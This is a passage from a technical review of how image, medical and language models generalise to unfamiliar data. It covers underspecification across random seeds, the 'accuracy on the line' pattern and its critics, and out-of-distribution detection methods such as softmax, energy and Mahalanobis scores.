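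However, the table also shows that the copies have much in common. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by an average of 56 points, and a typical copy was only 2.4 points from that average. Even the best seed gives a model that gets most pixelated photographs wrong. BiT beat ResNet-50 on every test by margins far larger than the effect of the seed, as accuracy on the line would predict, though BiT's extra training data may also have helped.

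D'Amour and colleagues reply that changing the seed explores only a small part of the set of near-optimal models, so their method underestimates the problem. Marx and colleagues' experiments on rearrest predictions support this, because ordinary retraining found far less ambiguity than a deliberate search did. But for image classifiers, the idea that equally good models vary much more than changing the seed shows remains a conjecture until someone trains those models.

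The ObjectNet result is the weakest of these. The copies differed by more than chance would explain, but the standard deviation was half a point or less, which would matter little to a user. For BiT, the copies' ranking on held-out data partly predicted their ranking on ObjectNet, with a rank correlation of 0.47 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). For ResNet-50, the correlation was 0.22, with a confidence interval that included zero.

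Pairs of copies disagreed much more often on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. Two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers for 16.0% of ImageNet photographs and 50.9% of ObjectNet ones, and for BiT the figures were 6.4% and 25.3%. The copies also made many more errors on ObjectNet, which leaves more room for disagreement, so the increase alone is not strong evidence that they fail differently. Disagreement divided by the error rate rose from 0.66 on ImageNet to 0.69 on ObjectNet for ResNet-50, and from 0.46 to 0.53 for BiT. This comparison is rough, because ObjectNet covers only 113 of ImageNet's classes, but it suggests that most of the extra disagreement came from the extra errors.

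### Genes, eyes, skin and kidneys

Many genetic variants occur together so consistently that a genetic risk score can use one in place of another, much like the two thermometers in the greenhouse. Developers therefore group the variants into clusters and keep one from each. D'Amour and colleagues used data from the UK Biobank, a research database of mostly British volunteers, to make 1,000 scores for predicting pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of variants.

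The scores were about equally accurate on held-out British volunteers, but their accuracy varied far more on volunteers the researchers classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between the scores' accuracy in the two groups was only 0.135. A widely used rule for choosing the variants did slightly better than random choice on the British data and no better than random on the other group. Some of the scores were acceptably accurate on the second group, but the held-out test results did not show which ones.

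The same researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random seed for fine-tuning. Accuracy varied more between copies on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference (p = 0.007), although there were only 287 photographs from the new camera.

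The researchers also compared two of the copies for calibration, meaning how well a model's predicted probabilities match the actual frequency of disease. The copies' calibration was nearly identical on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different on the new one. A hospital that had checked the predicted probabilities on its old cameras would therefore not know whether to trust them on a new camera. The researchers compared only two copies, so it is unclear how common such differences are.

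The results for skin are less convincing. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a classifier for skin conditions and measured their accuracy separately for each skin type. They tested whether accuracy varied more between copies within a skin type than within random groups of the same size. The p-values were 0.29, 0.54, 0.03 and 0.42 for types II to V on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from light to dark. If the four tests were independent, at least one p-value as low as 0.03 would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The researchers call these figures exploratory.

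The last medical example is a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. It uses the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Hospitals do most blood tests in the morning and order extra ones for patients who need closer watching. So the timing and choice of tests partly reflect how the hospital works, which may differ at another hospital.

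The researchers trained 15 versions, using five seeds for each of three network types, and all had similar held-out scores. They then changed the time of day in the test records and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to kidney injury. Accuracy fell and varied more between versions. The edits reversed many decisions in two versions that differed only in their seed, but the reversals were mostly for different patients or at different times.

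The models seem to have used hospital routine as a cue, as in the structural case, but how much they depended on it varied with the seed. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time of day was just as accurate on held-out records, so the models didn't need it to reach that accuracy. One weakness is that the edits were artificial. D'Amour and colleagues also acknowledge that kidney function varies over the day, so a sound model might use the time a little.

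### Language models and stereotypes

D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT, an early language model, and fine-tuned each copy 20 times per task, giving 100 models for each task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. As a stress test, the researchers had the models rate how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. They then measured how strongly the difference between the two ratings correlated with the share of women in each profession in US labour statistics.

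This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 models. In a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, all the models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate, but a similar correlation with the labour statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found a range about as wide, 0.31 to 0.55, across different types of model. In both tasks, accuracy was only weakly related to reliance on gender, so a model does not need strong stereotypes to be accurate. Every model had still learned the stereotypes to some extent.

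The pretraining seed mattered as well as the fine-tuning seed. Models fine-tuned from the same copy of BERT tended to have similar correlations, especially in the pronoun task. On a separate benchmark of social stereotypes, the five copies differed by 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard, even though those six differed in size, design and training data. A developer who tests only one copy of a model may therefore learn little about the design in general.

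The same pattern appeared in a task where models judge whether one sentence follows from another. Held-out accuracy stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, but results varied much more on stress tests designed to defeat shortcuts, such as assuming that sentences with many words in common must agree. Held-out accuracy partly predicted how well models handled misspelled sentences (rank correlations of 0.40 and 0.43) but barely predicted how well they did on tests of the word-overlap shortcut (0.07). Most of the stress tests were also only weakly correlated with one another, so passing one is weak evidence that a model will pass another.

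### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated a much wider range of models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks. They plotted held-out accuracy against accuracy on data from a new source for more than 3,000 models, and in many cases the points fell almost exactly on a line.

The line explained 99.7% of the variation for 1,060 models trained on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected imitation of its test set. It explained 99.6% for 219 ImageNet models on a similar imitation, and 98.4% for 162 models tested on satellite images from later years. For photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations, it explained 88% for models pretrained on ImageNet and 54% for the rest. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, training a model for longer, using more of the same data or changing the model's size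 moved the model along the line but not off it.

The lines are straight only after the probit transform, which converts an accuracy into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Suppose that moving to a new source subtracts 0.5 on this scale. A model with 84.1% accuracy then falls to 69.1%, while one with 97.7% falls only to 93.3%. A model can therefore be on the line and still lose a lot of accuracy. Drawing the line also requires correct answers from the new source.

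Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model in which such a line appears. There are two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and an input is a list of d numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean yμ and standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier picks the class from the sign of θ · x, where θ holds its weights. Writing Φ⁻¹ for the probit transform and |θ| for the length of θ, its accuracy satisfies

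Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = θ · μ / (σ|θ|).

On the new source, μ becomes αμ + βΔ and σ becomes γσ, where α, β and γ are fixed numbers and Δ is a random direction of length 1. Substituting these gives

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + (β/γσ) (θ · Δ)/|θ|.

The first term on the right is a straight line that is the same for every classifier. The second term differs between classifiers, but a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any given θ, so the term is typically about β/(γσ√d). With 100,000 dimensions, √d is about 316 and the term is nearly zero.

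The result requires Δ to be independent of the classifiers. If someone chooses Δ with knowledge of θ, much as D'Amour and colleagues computed a shift to harm one particular network, the last term can be large. The two mathematical results are therefore consistent. Real changes may fit neither, because a new scanner could alter features that many models use, in which case the direction of the shift would not be random.

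Miller and colleagues also report cases with no clear line. When they added random noise to CIFAR-10 photographs, the line explained only 44% of the variation, but this rose to 93% when the noise had the same statistical pattern as the photographs. The most serious exception is Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for breast cancer detection, where the new source is another hospital. Models with 95% held-out accuracy scored between about 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, and 95% at the new hospital. This variation remained after averaging ten runs of each model, so design choices must matter there as well as the seed.

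### Critics of the line

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that, on Camelyon17, accuracy at the new hospital could fall as held-out accuracy rose. They took ten networks that differed in their original seed, froze everything but the last layer, and retrained that layer with different seeds and for different lengths of time. They also used a method that pushes models trained together to rely on different features. For some networks, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with held-out accuracy and then fell. The same thing happens in the table of skin-lesion errors as the weight on the ink grows.

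Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed the falling pattern because of how they chose their models. When they kept only the models trained for a fixed time and pooled all ten networks in one plot, the pattern disappeared. The plot instead showed a vertical band of models with similar held-out accuracy but varied accuracy elsewhere, which looks like plain underspecification. A study that keeps only the models with the best held-out accuracy can also miss the pattern, because it discards models that might do better elsewhere.

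They found falling patterns, to varying degrees, in four of five further datasets, but do not claim to know how common these are. On Camelyon17 the pattern was clearest among the deliberately diversified models, which had only their last layer retrained. The trade-off there is not inevitable, because methods that build in more knowledge of the task have beaten all of these models at both the old and the new hospitals.

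In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive the conditions under which data from a new source would reveal that models rely on misleading cues. They show that the correlation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the new data disappears under those conditions. They found that most leading benchmarks still have this correlation, and conclude that these benchmarks do not test what researchers use them to test. They suggest collecting data around natural upheavals such as a pandemic.

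If a benchmark contains no cue that misleads on the new source, a high score is not evidence that a model would resist one. That does not make the benchmarks unrepresentative. If most changes in practice leave the useful cues intact, benchmarks whose results fall on a line are a fair sample of those changes.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for failures hidden by benchmark averages. In one experiment they trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to tell whether an image showed any abnormality, and tested them on a fifth collection of 71,433 images. Across the models, accuracy on held-out images from the first four collections had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on the fifth. They then searched the fifth collection for a subset on which models with higher held-out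 accuracy did worse, and found one of 55,000 images, 77% of the collection, with a correlation of −0.60.

The correlation is positive overall, so the rise in accuracy must come from the other 23% of images. Salaudeen and colleagues found that the result held for models they had not used in the search, including models of a different design. The images that models most often misclassified gave a correlation near zero, so the subset was not just a collection of difficult images. Other datasets had much smaller subsets of this kind. In one collection of drawings and photographs, the largest made up about 6% of the new images.

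However, the researchers selected the images to produce a negative correlation, and the subset doesn't correspond to a group of patients a doctor would recognise. The main example of a difference was one category of lung-lining abnormality, which made up 68% of the subset and 61% of the whole collection. The researchers wrote in an earlier version that the line is often a product of pooling different kinds of examples, but in the conference version's abstract they say only that it "can be". MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* suggests that hospitals use such subsets to improve their models, but a hospital would need correct answers for its own images to find the subsets.

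### Averages and equals

The low correlations that D'Amour and colleagues found can coexist with Miller and colleagues' nearly perfect lines. Suppose that each model's accuracy on a new source is its held-out accuracy minus ten points, plus a random deviation with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Among models whose held-out accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 points, the line explains

15² / (15² + 1.5²) = 99%

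of the variation. Among retrained copies whose held-out accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.1 points, it explains

0.1² / (0.1² + 1.5²) = 0.4%,

which is a correlation of about 0.07. The deviations are the same size in both groups. The correlation vanishes in the second because the copies hardly differ in held-out accuracy, so there is almost nothing for it to predict. A low correlation among equals is therefore weak evidence against the line, including the 0.135 for genetic scores.

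The size of the deviations is more informative, and the two views can conflict on it. Miller and colleagues conjecture that for certain changes of source, such as the imitation of ImageNet's test set, no model trained in the ordinary way deviates from the line by more than one percentage point. The small differences on ObjectNet would fit such a conjecture. The results on pixelated photographs would fit less well, and on Camelyon17 equally accurate models differ by up to 45 points. A developer who doesn't know which of these cases a new hospital will resemble cannot assume that the choice among equally accurate models is harmless.

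Accuracy is also an average over examples, so two models can have the same accuracy on a new source and be wrong about different people, as the two kidney models partly were. The line may be enough for an administrator who wants to know how many errors to expect, but it doesn't help a doctor decide whether to trust the prediction for a particular patient.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

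D'Amour and colleagues held accuracy nearly constant and varied the random seed, while Miller and colleagues compared models across a wide range of accuracy. A better test would combine the two approaches. Researchers would train networks of several designs and sizes, each with dozens of seeds, and save versions throughout training, including those with lower held-out accuracy. They would then test them all on data from several new sources with known correct answers.

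If accuracy on the line is the right explanation, models with equal held-out accuracy should score almost the same on each new source. If the models are underspecified, their scores should differ by more than chance, so the models that do better on one random half of the test set should also do better on the other. A drop shared by all the models would fit the structural explanation, but it could also occur because the new images are harder or because ordinary training always favours the same shortcut.

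To settle that, the researchers would have to remove the suspected cue from the training data, for example by cropping out the ink, and train again. If the best achievable accuracy on the original held-out data falls, models need the cue to reach the higher accuracy, and the fault is structural. If it stays the same, sound models were available but ordinary training did not select them. The preliminary kidney experiment, in which removing the time of day did not reduce accuracy, is a small example of the second outcome. Such experiments work only for cues that someone already suspects, and people cannot see many of the features that networks use in medical images.

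## The view that a model's own outputs can reveal unfamiliar input

Removing a cue from the training data helps only if someone already suspects the cue. Many researchers hope for a more general safeguard, a number computed from the trained model that changes whenever an input is unlike the training data.

In the university lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) calls model uncertainty the "premier method" for detecting unfamiliar input, because it measures how much the model has learned about a particular input. It should be close to zero near the training data and high far from them. In the notes' main illustration, a network learns a sine curve from points between −π and π. Outside that range, its predictions diverge from the true curve, but its margin of error also widens, so a user could tell from the margin alone where to stop trusting the predictions.

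Some estimates of this uncertainty compare several models, but most users have only one. Valdenegro-Toro says a detector should be easy to add to a trained model, need no retraining and not reduce accuracy on familiar data. Scores computed from a trained network meet all three requirements. Other researchers change the network itself. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, proposes a network that can assign belief to a set of classes, such as "cat or dog", without dividing it between them.

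### Four scores

The oldest of these scores is the top softmax probability. If f_c(x) is the logit for class c, it is

s(x) = max over c of exp(f_c(x)) / Σⱼ exp(f_j(x)).

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using a network's confidence as a baseline for detecting unfamiliar inputs, after finding that networks are usually less confident on these than on familiar ones. The intuition is that an unfamiliar image contains weak cues for several classes, so no logit is much higher than the rest.

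The energy score keeps the overall level of the logits, which the softmax ignores:

E(x) = T log Σ_c exp(f_c(x)/T).

T is a constant, usually 1. The score is close to the largest logit, so logits of 6 and 1 score about 6.0, while logits of −44 and −49 score about −44.0, even though both pairs have the same softmax. A low score suggests that the network detected little evidence for any class. Some papers put a minus sign in front, so a high score has this meaning instead. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that unfamiliar inputs will get low scores, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax, and therefore the usual training loss, unchanged. The energy score relies on networks tending to give familiar inputs higher logits anyway.

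Other scores use the network's features, the list of numbers z that it computes just before the logits. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far z lies from the nearest class average. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, give the standard form:

S(z) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

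Here μ_c is the average of the features over the training examples of class c. The covariance matrix Σ records how much the features vary around those averages, and how they vary together. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ expresses distance in standard deviations. A gap of 3 along a feature with a standard deviation of 3 adds 1 to the score. A gap of 2 along a feature with a standard deviation of 1 adds 4. Without class labels, a developer can use one average and one covariance matrix for all the data.

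A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from z to the closest training example, or to the k-th closest. Diers and Pigorsch (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, describe this as an indirect estimate of density, since a point far from its neighbours lies where data are sparse. The score makes no assumption about the shape of a class. If the cats in a dataset formed two separate clumps, their average could fall in the empty space between them. A picture there would have a Mahalanobis distance near zero, as if it were typical, but a large nearest-neighbour distance.

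### Where the scores disagree

Suppose a cat-dog classifier has only two features, which also serve as its logits for "cat" and "dog". Cats average (8, 2) and dogs average (2, 8). Each feature varies independently around these averages with a standard deviation of 2.

| Picture | Logits (cat, dog) | Top softmax | Energy score | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | (8, 2) | 0.998 | 8.0 | 0 |
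| Blurred cat | (6, 5) | 0.731 | 6.3 | 3.25 |
| Distant aeroplane | (3, −2) | 0.993 | 3.0 | 10.25 |
| Close-up aeroplane | (16, 2) | over 0.999 | 16.0 | 16 |

A low softmax score, a low energy score or a high Mahalanobis score marks a picture as unfamiliar. The softmax score is lowest for the blurred cat and in the normal range for both aeroplanes. The energy score is lowest for the distant aeroplane, but it is higher for the close-up aeroplane than for a real cat, because the close-up's outlines exaggerate the cues for "cat". The Mahalanobis score is higher for both aeroplanes than for the cats, but only because neither aeroplane has the features of a typical cat.

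To turn a score into a detector, the developer computes it for held-out familiar examples and sets a threshold that a chosen share of them pass. *MM++* (2026), which proposes a new detector, uses the common choice of 95%. In the example above, a cat's Mahalanobis score exceeds t with probability exp(−t/2), if we ignore the few cats that lie closer to the dogs' average. A threshold of −2 ln 0.05, or about 6, therefore passes 95% of cats. It accepts the blurred cat and flags both aeroplanes. Passing 99.5% of cats would reduce false alarms, but it would require a threshold of about 10.6, which lets the distant aeroplane through.

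Setting the threshold requires no unfamiliar examples. The threshold fixes the false-alarm rate, but only for inputs from the training distribution. How many unfamiliar inputs go undetected depends on what those inputs are.

### Training on strange examples

Outlier exposure changes the network by training it to be unsure about chosen strange inputs. Diers and Pigorsch give its loss function as

E_in[ℓ(f(x), y)] + λ E_out[H(f(x), U)].

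The first term is the usual loss on familiar examples. The second is an average over the unfamiliar ones, where U gives every class the same probability, H is the cross-entropy between U and the prediction, and λ sets the term's weight. With two classes, H is −½(ln p_cat + ln p_dog). H is 2.51 for an aeroplane that the network labels "cat, 99.3%" and 0.69 for an even split, so training pushes the prediction towards 50%. A blurred pet may also get 50%, but a user who sends every uncertain case to a person may not need to distinguish it from an aeroplane.

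Researchers disagree about whether this training carries over to other kinds of strange input. Diers and Pigorsch say it usually does. They trained a second classifier to recognise the softmax outputs that a network gives for photographs of food, and report that it also detected other unfamiliar pictures. Valdenegro-Toro discusses a related method, which adds an output to the network and trains it to separate familiar from strange data. He writes in his lecture notes that it works on the strange data used in training but fails on other kinds, and recommends it only where developers know what to expect.

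The usual benchmarks are a fairly easy test of this. *AOE* (2026) treats 200 ImageNet classes as familiar, trains on the other 800 as outliers, and tests on further collections of photographs. Success shows that the training carries over from some photographs to others. A hospital preparing for an unknown scanner may have no comparable set of outliers to train on.

### How well detectors do

Detectors do best on "far" tests, where the unfamiliar data differ from the familiar in both content and style. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on pictures of clothing. The uncertainty score had an AUROC of 0.97, although the network assigned very high confidence to some of the clothes. "Near" tests use unfamiliar inputs that resemble the familiar ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports results for a detector built on CLIP, a model trained to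 match pictures with text. With CIFAR-10 photographs as the familiar data, the detector accepted as familiar 0.00% of handwritten digits but 37.26% of photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes.

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on eight networks that classify photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They also built a harder test from ImageNet's validation images. Annotators in an earlier project could not confidently assign 2,597 of the 50,000 images to any class. The team checked each of these and kept 655 that clearly showed something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb (a small freshwater fish) that ImageNet labels an electric ray.

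The table gives the FPR@95, the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar, for two of the networks. ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet, while EVA02-L, which did best on the older tests, was first trained on larger collections.

| Unfamiliar photographs | ResNet-50 | EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|
| Plants (iNaturalist) | 31.4% | 1.2% |
| Textures | 33.7% | 21.2% |
| NINCO, checked by hand for familiar objects | 59.4% | 16.9% |
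| SSB-hard, classes similar to ImageNet's | 73.1% | 33.1% |
| Average of 14 existing test sets | 57.1% | 21.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 80.2% | 65.0% |

These figures are optimistic because each comes from whichever detector did best on that test set, and a developer who doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs will arrive can't choose a detector that way. But some of the older test sets make detectors look worse than they are, because they contain objects that do belong to ImageNet classes. On hand-cleaned samples of 11 such sets, EVA02-L's average fell from 22.6% to 12.2%.

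No detector is best on every test. One called ASH removes part of a network's features before computing an energy score. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports that ASH with ResNet-50 accepted an average of only 19.49% of unfamiliar images on far tests, where the images differ greatly from the training data. Rozumnyi and colleagues found a version of ASH among the weakest detectors on Fi-ImageNet-1k, where it accepted between 86% and 96% of unfamiliar images, depending on the network.

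Which score does better can also depend on the measure. For EVA02-L on the new images, the energy score did slightly better than the softmax on FPR@95 (67.2% against 70.5%, where lower is better) but worse on AUROC (0.689 against 0.744, where higher is better). The Mahalanobis distance did better than both on each measure, at 66.7% and 0.833.

### What pretraining added

EVA02-L differs from ResNet-50 in size and design as well as in pretraining, so pretraining may not account for the whole fall from 57.1% to 21.2%. Size alone doesn't explain it, since DINOv3-7B, which is more than twenty times larger than EVA02-L, averaged 27.8%. EVA02-L had also trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection from which several of the test sets take their images, so it may have learned to recognise some of the supposedly unfamiliar classes before developers narrowed it to the familiar 1,000. Pretraining might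 help less with images that no large collection contains.

Barkley and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, using three sizes of the same image network, DINOv3, with no further training. They fitted the label-free Mahalanobis distance to 200 ImageNet classes and tested it on NINCO and SSB-hard. The average AUROC rose from 0.707 for the smallest network to 0.797 and then 0.887. For text, they tested whether a detector could recognise requests outside an assistant's range. The AUROC rose from 0.856 with the smallest of three Qwen3 language models to 0.903 with the largest. The trend did not hold in every test. In one that separated film reviews from other writing, the much older BERT reached 0.965, compared with 0.951 for the largest Qwen3 model.

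They also compared the Mahalanobis distance with a more elaborate detector and found that the average gap between the two on the two image tests shrank from 0.093 to 0.005 as the network grew. They suggest that the choice of detector matters less with better features. Rozumnyi and colleagues' results suggest that this does not hold for all detectors. With DINOv3-7B, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance accepted 93.0% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images, while a refined version that first rescales all feature vectors to the same length accepted 64.4%.

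Networks that classify more accurately are not always better at detecting unfamiliar input, either. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) reports that networks can differ in accuracy by more than ten percentage points without differing in detection. The kind of pretraining seems to matter. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that, with a nearest-neighbour score on its features, DINOv2 beat every other pretrained model in the comparison. DINOv2 learned from images without labels.

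### When detection is possible in principle

A benchmark covers only the unfamiliar data that someone chose to collect. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when a detector's performance can be guaranteed. The algorithm sees n examples from the familiar source and none from the unfamiliar one. Detection is learnable for a set of possible pairs of sources if a single algorithm's error approaches the lowest error possible for its class of detectors as n grows, at a rate that holds for every pair.

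They prove that detection is not learnable if the collection contains all possible pairs, because the sources in a pair can overlap. Suppose blank images make up 20% of the familiar inputs and 20% of the unfamiliar ones. If 1% of all inputs are unfamiliar, accepting blanks causes errors on 0.2% of inputs and rejecting them causes errors on 19.8%. If 90% are unfamiliar, accepting blanks causes errors on 18% and rejecting them causes errors on 2%. The better rule depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, which the training examples do not show.

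Ruling out overlap between the sources of familiar and unfamiliar inputs does not guarantee that detection is learnable, because unfamiliar inputs can still lie in the gaps between training examples. Fang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, detection over all non-overlapping pairs of sources is not learnable for any class of detectors with a finite VC dimension. (The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that a class can sort into two groups in every possible way.) For standard fully connected networks, and for softmax and energy detectors built on them, such detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough.

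Digital images of a fixed size meet that condition, but the guarantee has little practical value. A detector could satisfy it by memorising the training images and rejecting everything else. Such a detector would be useful only after it had seen nearly every familiar image that could occur.

Unfamiliar inputs are easier to detect if a gap separates them from familiar ones. Suppose familiar inputs have values between 0 and 10, and unfamiliar inputs are always more than 2 away from every familiar value. A detector that accepts everything within 2 of a training example will never accept an unfamiliar input. It will also accept every familiar input once there is a training example within 2 of every value from 0 to 10. Fang and colleagues show that nearest-neighbour detection succeeds in this way, given enough data, if the inputs lie in a bounded region and the familiar classes are learnable.

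Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, extend this to unbounded regions, although it is then impossible to know in advance how many examples the detector needs. They also show that detection can work without a gap if the probability density of either source varies smoothly enough, because few inputs can then lie close to the boundary. But they disprove Fang and colleagues' conjecture that a finite VC dimension is enough whenever the class contains a perfect detector.

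The guarantees require the developer to know the width of the gap or the degree of smoothness, and real data do not come with that information. Fang and colleagues conclude that far detection is learnable under suitable conditions, that near detection may not be, and that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang and Li (2024) adapt the theory to the usual evaluation measures and again find that detection is possible in some cases and impossible in others.

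### What the features must contain

A detector can use a difference between two kinds of picture only if the network's features preserve it. If an aeroplane and a cat produce the same features, they also produce the same logits and the same values for all four scores. In the two-feature example, an aeroplane at (8, 2) would pass every test as a typical cat. The view therefore holds only if the features a model learned for its task also separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

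Rozumnyi and colleagues provide some evidence that large pretrained models meet this condition for photographs. They used networks that can compare a picture with any written name, and flagged a picture as unfamiliar if it matched names outside the familiar classes too well. When a language model supplied close relatives of each familiar class as the outside names, the networks accepted an average of 58.6% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images as familiar. With the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, the average fell to 13.8%, and the best network accepted only 6.0%. So the features separated most of the unfamiliar objects from the familiar ones, but the detector needed the correct names to reject most of them.

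These networks had learned from pictures and text covering far more than the 1,000 familiar classes. A model trained for one narrow task is less likely to learn such features, and Li and colleagues argue that a classifier trained only on familiar classes cannot be expected to have them.

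## The view that ordinary training discards the warning signal

Li and colleagues think the search for a better score starts from a mistake. A user wants to know whether an input came from a different source than the training data, but the usual scores measure only how uncertain the model is between the known classes, or how unusual the input's features are. If cats are a known class and aeroplanes are not, an aeroplane can still have ordinary values on both measures, while a real cat can have unusual ones.

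Their criticism contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that training may leave no trace in the features of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The second is that even if a trace remains, a developer who has no unfamiliar examples can't tell where to look for it.

### Dogs with the features of cats

Li and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It correctly classified 95% of new photographs from these three classes. When they gave it photographs of dogs, the features it computed overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance, used to detect that the dogs were unfamiliar, had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Fur is enough to tell a cat from a truck, so nothing in training rewarded the network for learning how cats differ from dogs. In a similar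 test, a network trained only on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

Networks are also less certain about some inputs from the same source as their training data, such as the many ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes. Output-based scores distinguished these photographs from those in ImageNet-OOD, a collection showing objects outside ImageNet's classes, with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

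Across 14 networks and three collections of unfamiliar photographs, using the softmax score at the usual threshold misclassified an average of 66.5% of the photographs as familiar. Three other output-based scores, including the energy score, averaged over 60%. Individual results ranged from about 31% to 86%, so the averages combine fairly good detectors with nearly useless ones. These averages also exclude the feature-based scores, which Rozumnyi and colleagues mostly found to be better.

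The same study also tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on sentence pairs from two new sources. The scores accepted 95% to 96% of the pairs from SNLI, a collection based on image captions. A score unrelated to the source would accept 95%, so this is no better than guessing. For QNLI, which comes from questions about Wikipedia articles, the study's text gives a figure above 92%, but its table shows 83% to 88%.

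BART's confident answers on SNLI may well be correct, because SNLI sets the same task as BART's training data, with the same three possible answers. The scores failed to detect that the examples came from a new source, but this doesn't show that they failed to warn of errors.

### The oracle test

A detector may fail because the features lack the necessary information or because the detector uses them badly. To tell these causes apart, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that, unlike an ordinary detector, learns from labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar features. They tested it on new images from the same two sources and called its remaining error, 1 minus the AUROC, irreducible.

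Even the oracle could not fully separate ImageNet's photographs from the harder unfamiliar ones. Its error shrank slowly as networks grew, and was still over 5% on ImageNet-OOD with the largest version of DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million images.

"Irreducible" is slightly too strong, because a linear classifier cannot find every pattern and a nearest-neighbour score is not linear. In practice the difference may be small. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) fitted two classifiers to the features of ImageNet models. The linear one had an average AUROC of 0.989, and a small neural network had 0.991. They used other collections of unfamiliar images, so the result may not hold for ImageNet-OOD.

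Much of the error of real detectors was reducible. Li and colleagues kept only the directions in which the features varied most and used the unfamiliar images to decide how many to keep. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But the number of directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on textures and plants.

Irrelevant features add noise to the Mahalanobis score, which can hide an unfamiliar input. Suppose the features are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1. With k features, the score of a familiar input has a mean of k and a standard deviation of √(2k). An unfamiliar input that differs by 3 in one feature scores 9 more on average. If that is the only feature, familiar inputs average 1 with a standard deviation of 1.4, so the unfamiliar input's average of 10 stands out. With 200 features,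 familiar inputs average 200 with a standard deviation of 20, so the unfamiliar input's average of 209 is less than half a standard deviation above the familiar average.

### What an oracle learns

An oracle might succeed by learning what unfamiliar images have in common, or only how to recognise one collection. Lee and Kang tested this on 11 ImageNet networks and five collections of unfamiliar photographs. They fitted a linear classifier to one collection and tested it on other images from that collection, then fitted it to the other four and tested it on the one left out. They did the same for six network designs trained on CIFAR-100, with six unfamiliar collections. The table gives the classifiers' average AUROC and that of a distance-based score that was not fitted to any unfamiliar images.

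| Networks | Fitted to the same collection | Fitted to the other collections | No unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.891 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.945 | 0.747 | 0.808 |

Most of what the classifier learned was specific to the collection it was fitted to. For the CIFAR-100 networks, fitting the classifier to other unfamiliar collections gave worse results than using no unfamiliar collection.

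Lee and Kang explain the loss with geometry. Let Δ be the difference between the average features of an unfamiliar collection and those of the familiar images, measured in standard deviations. A linear classifier fitted to that collection points along Δ and separates the two groups by |Δ|. A classifier fitted to other collections points along their average difference, at an angle θ to Δ, and separates the groups by only |Δ| cos θ. The loss is therefore

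|Δ| (1 − cos θ).

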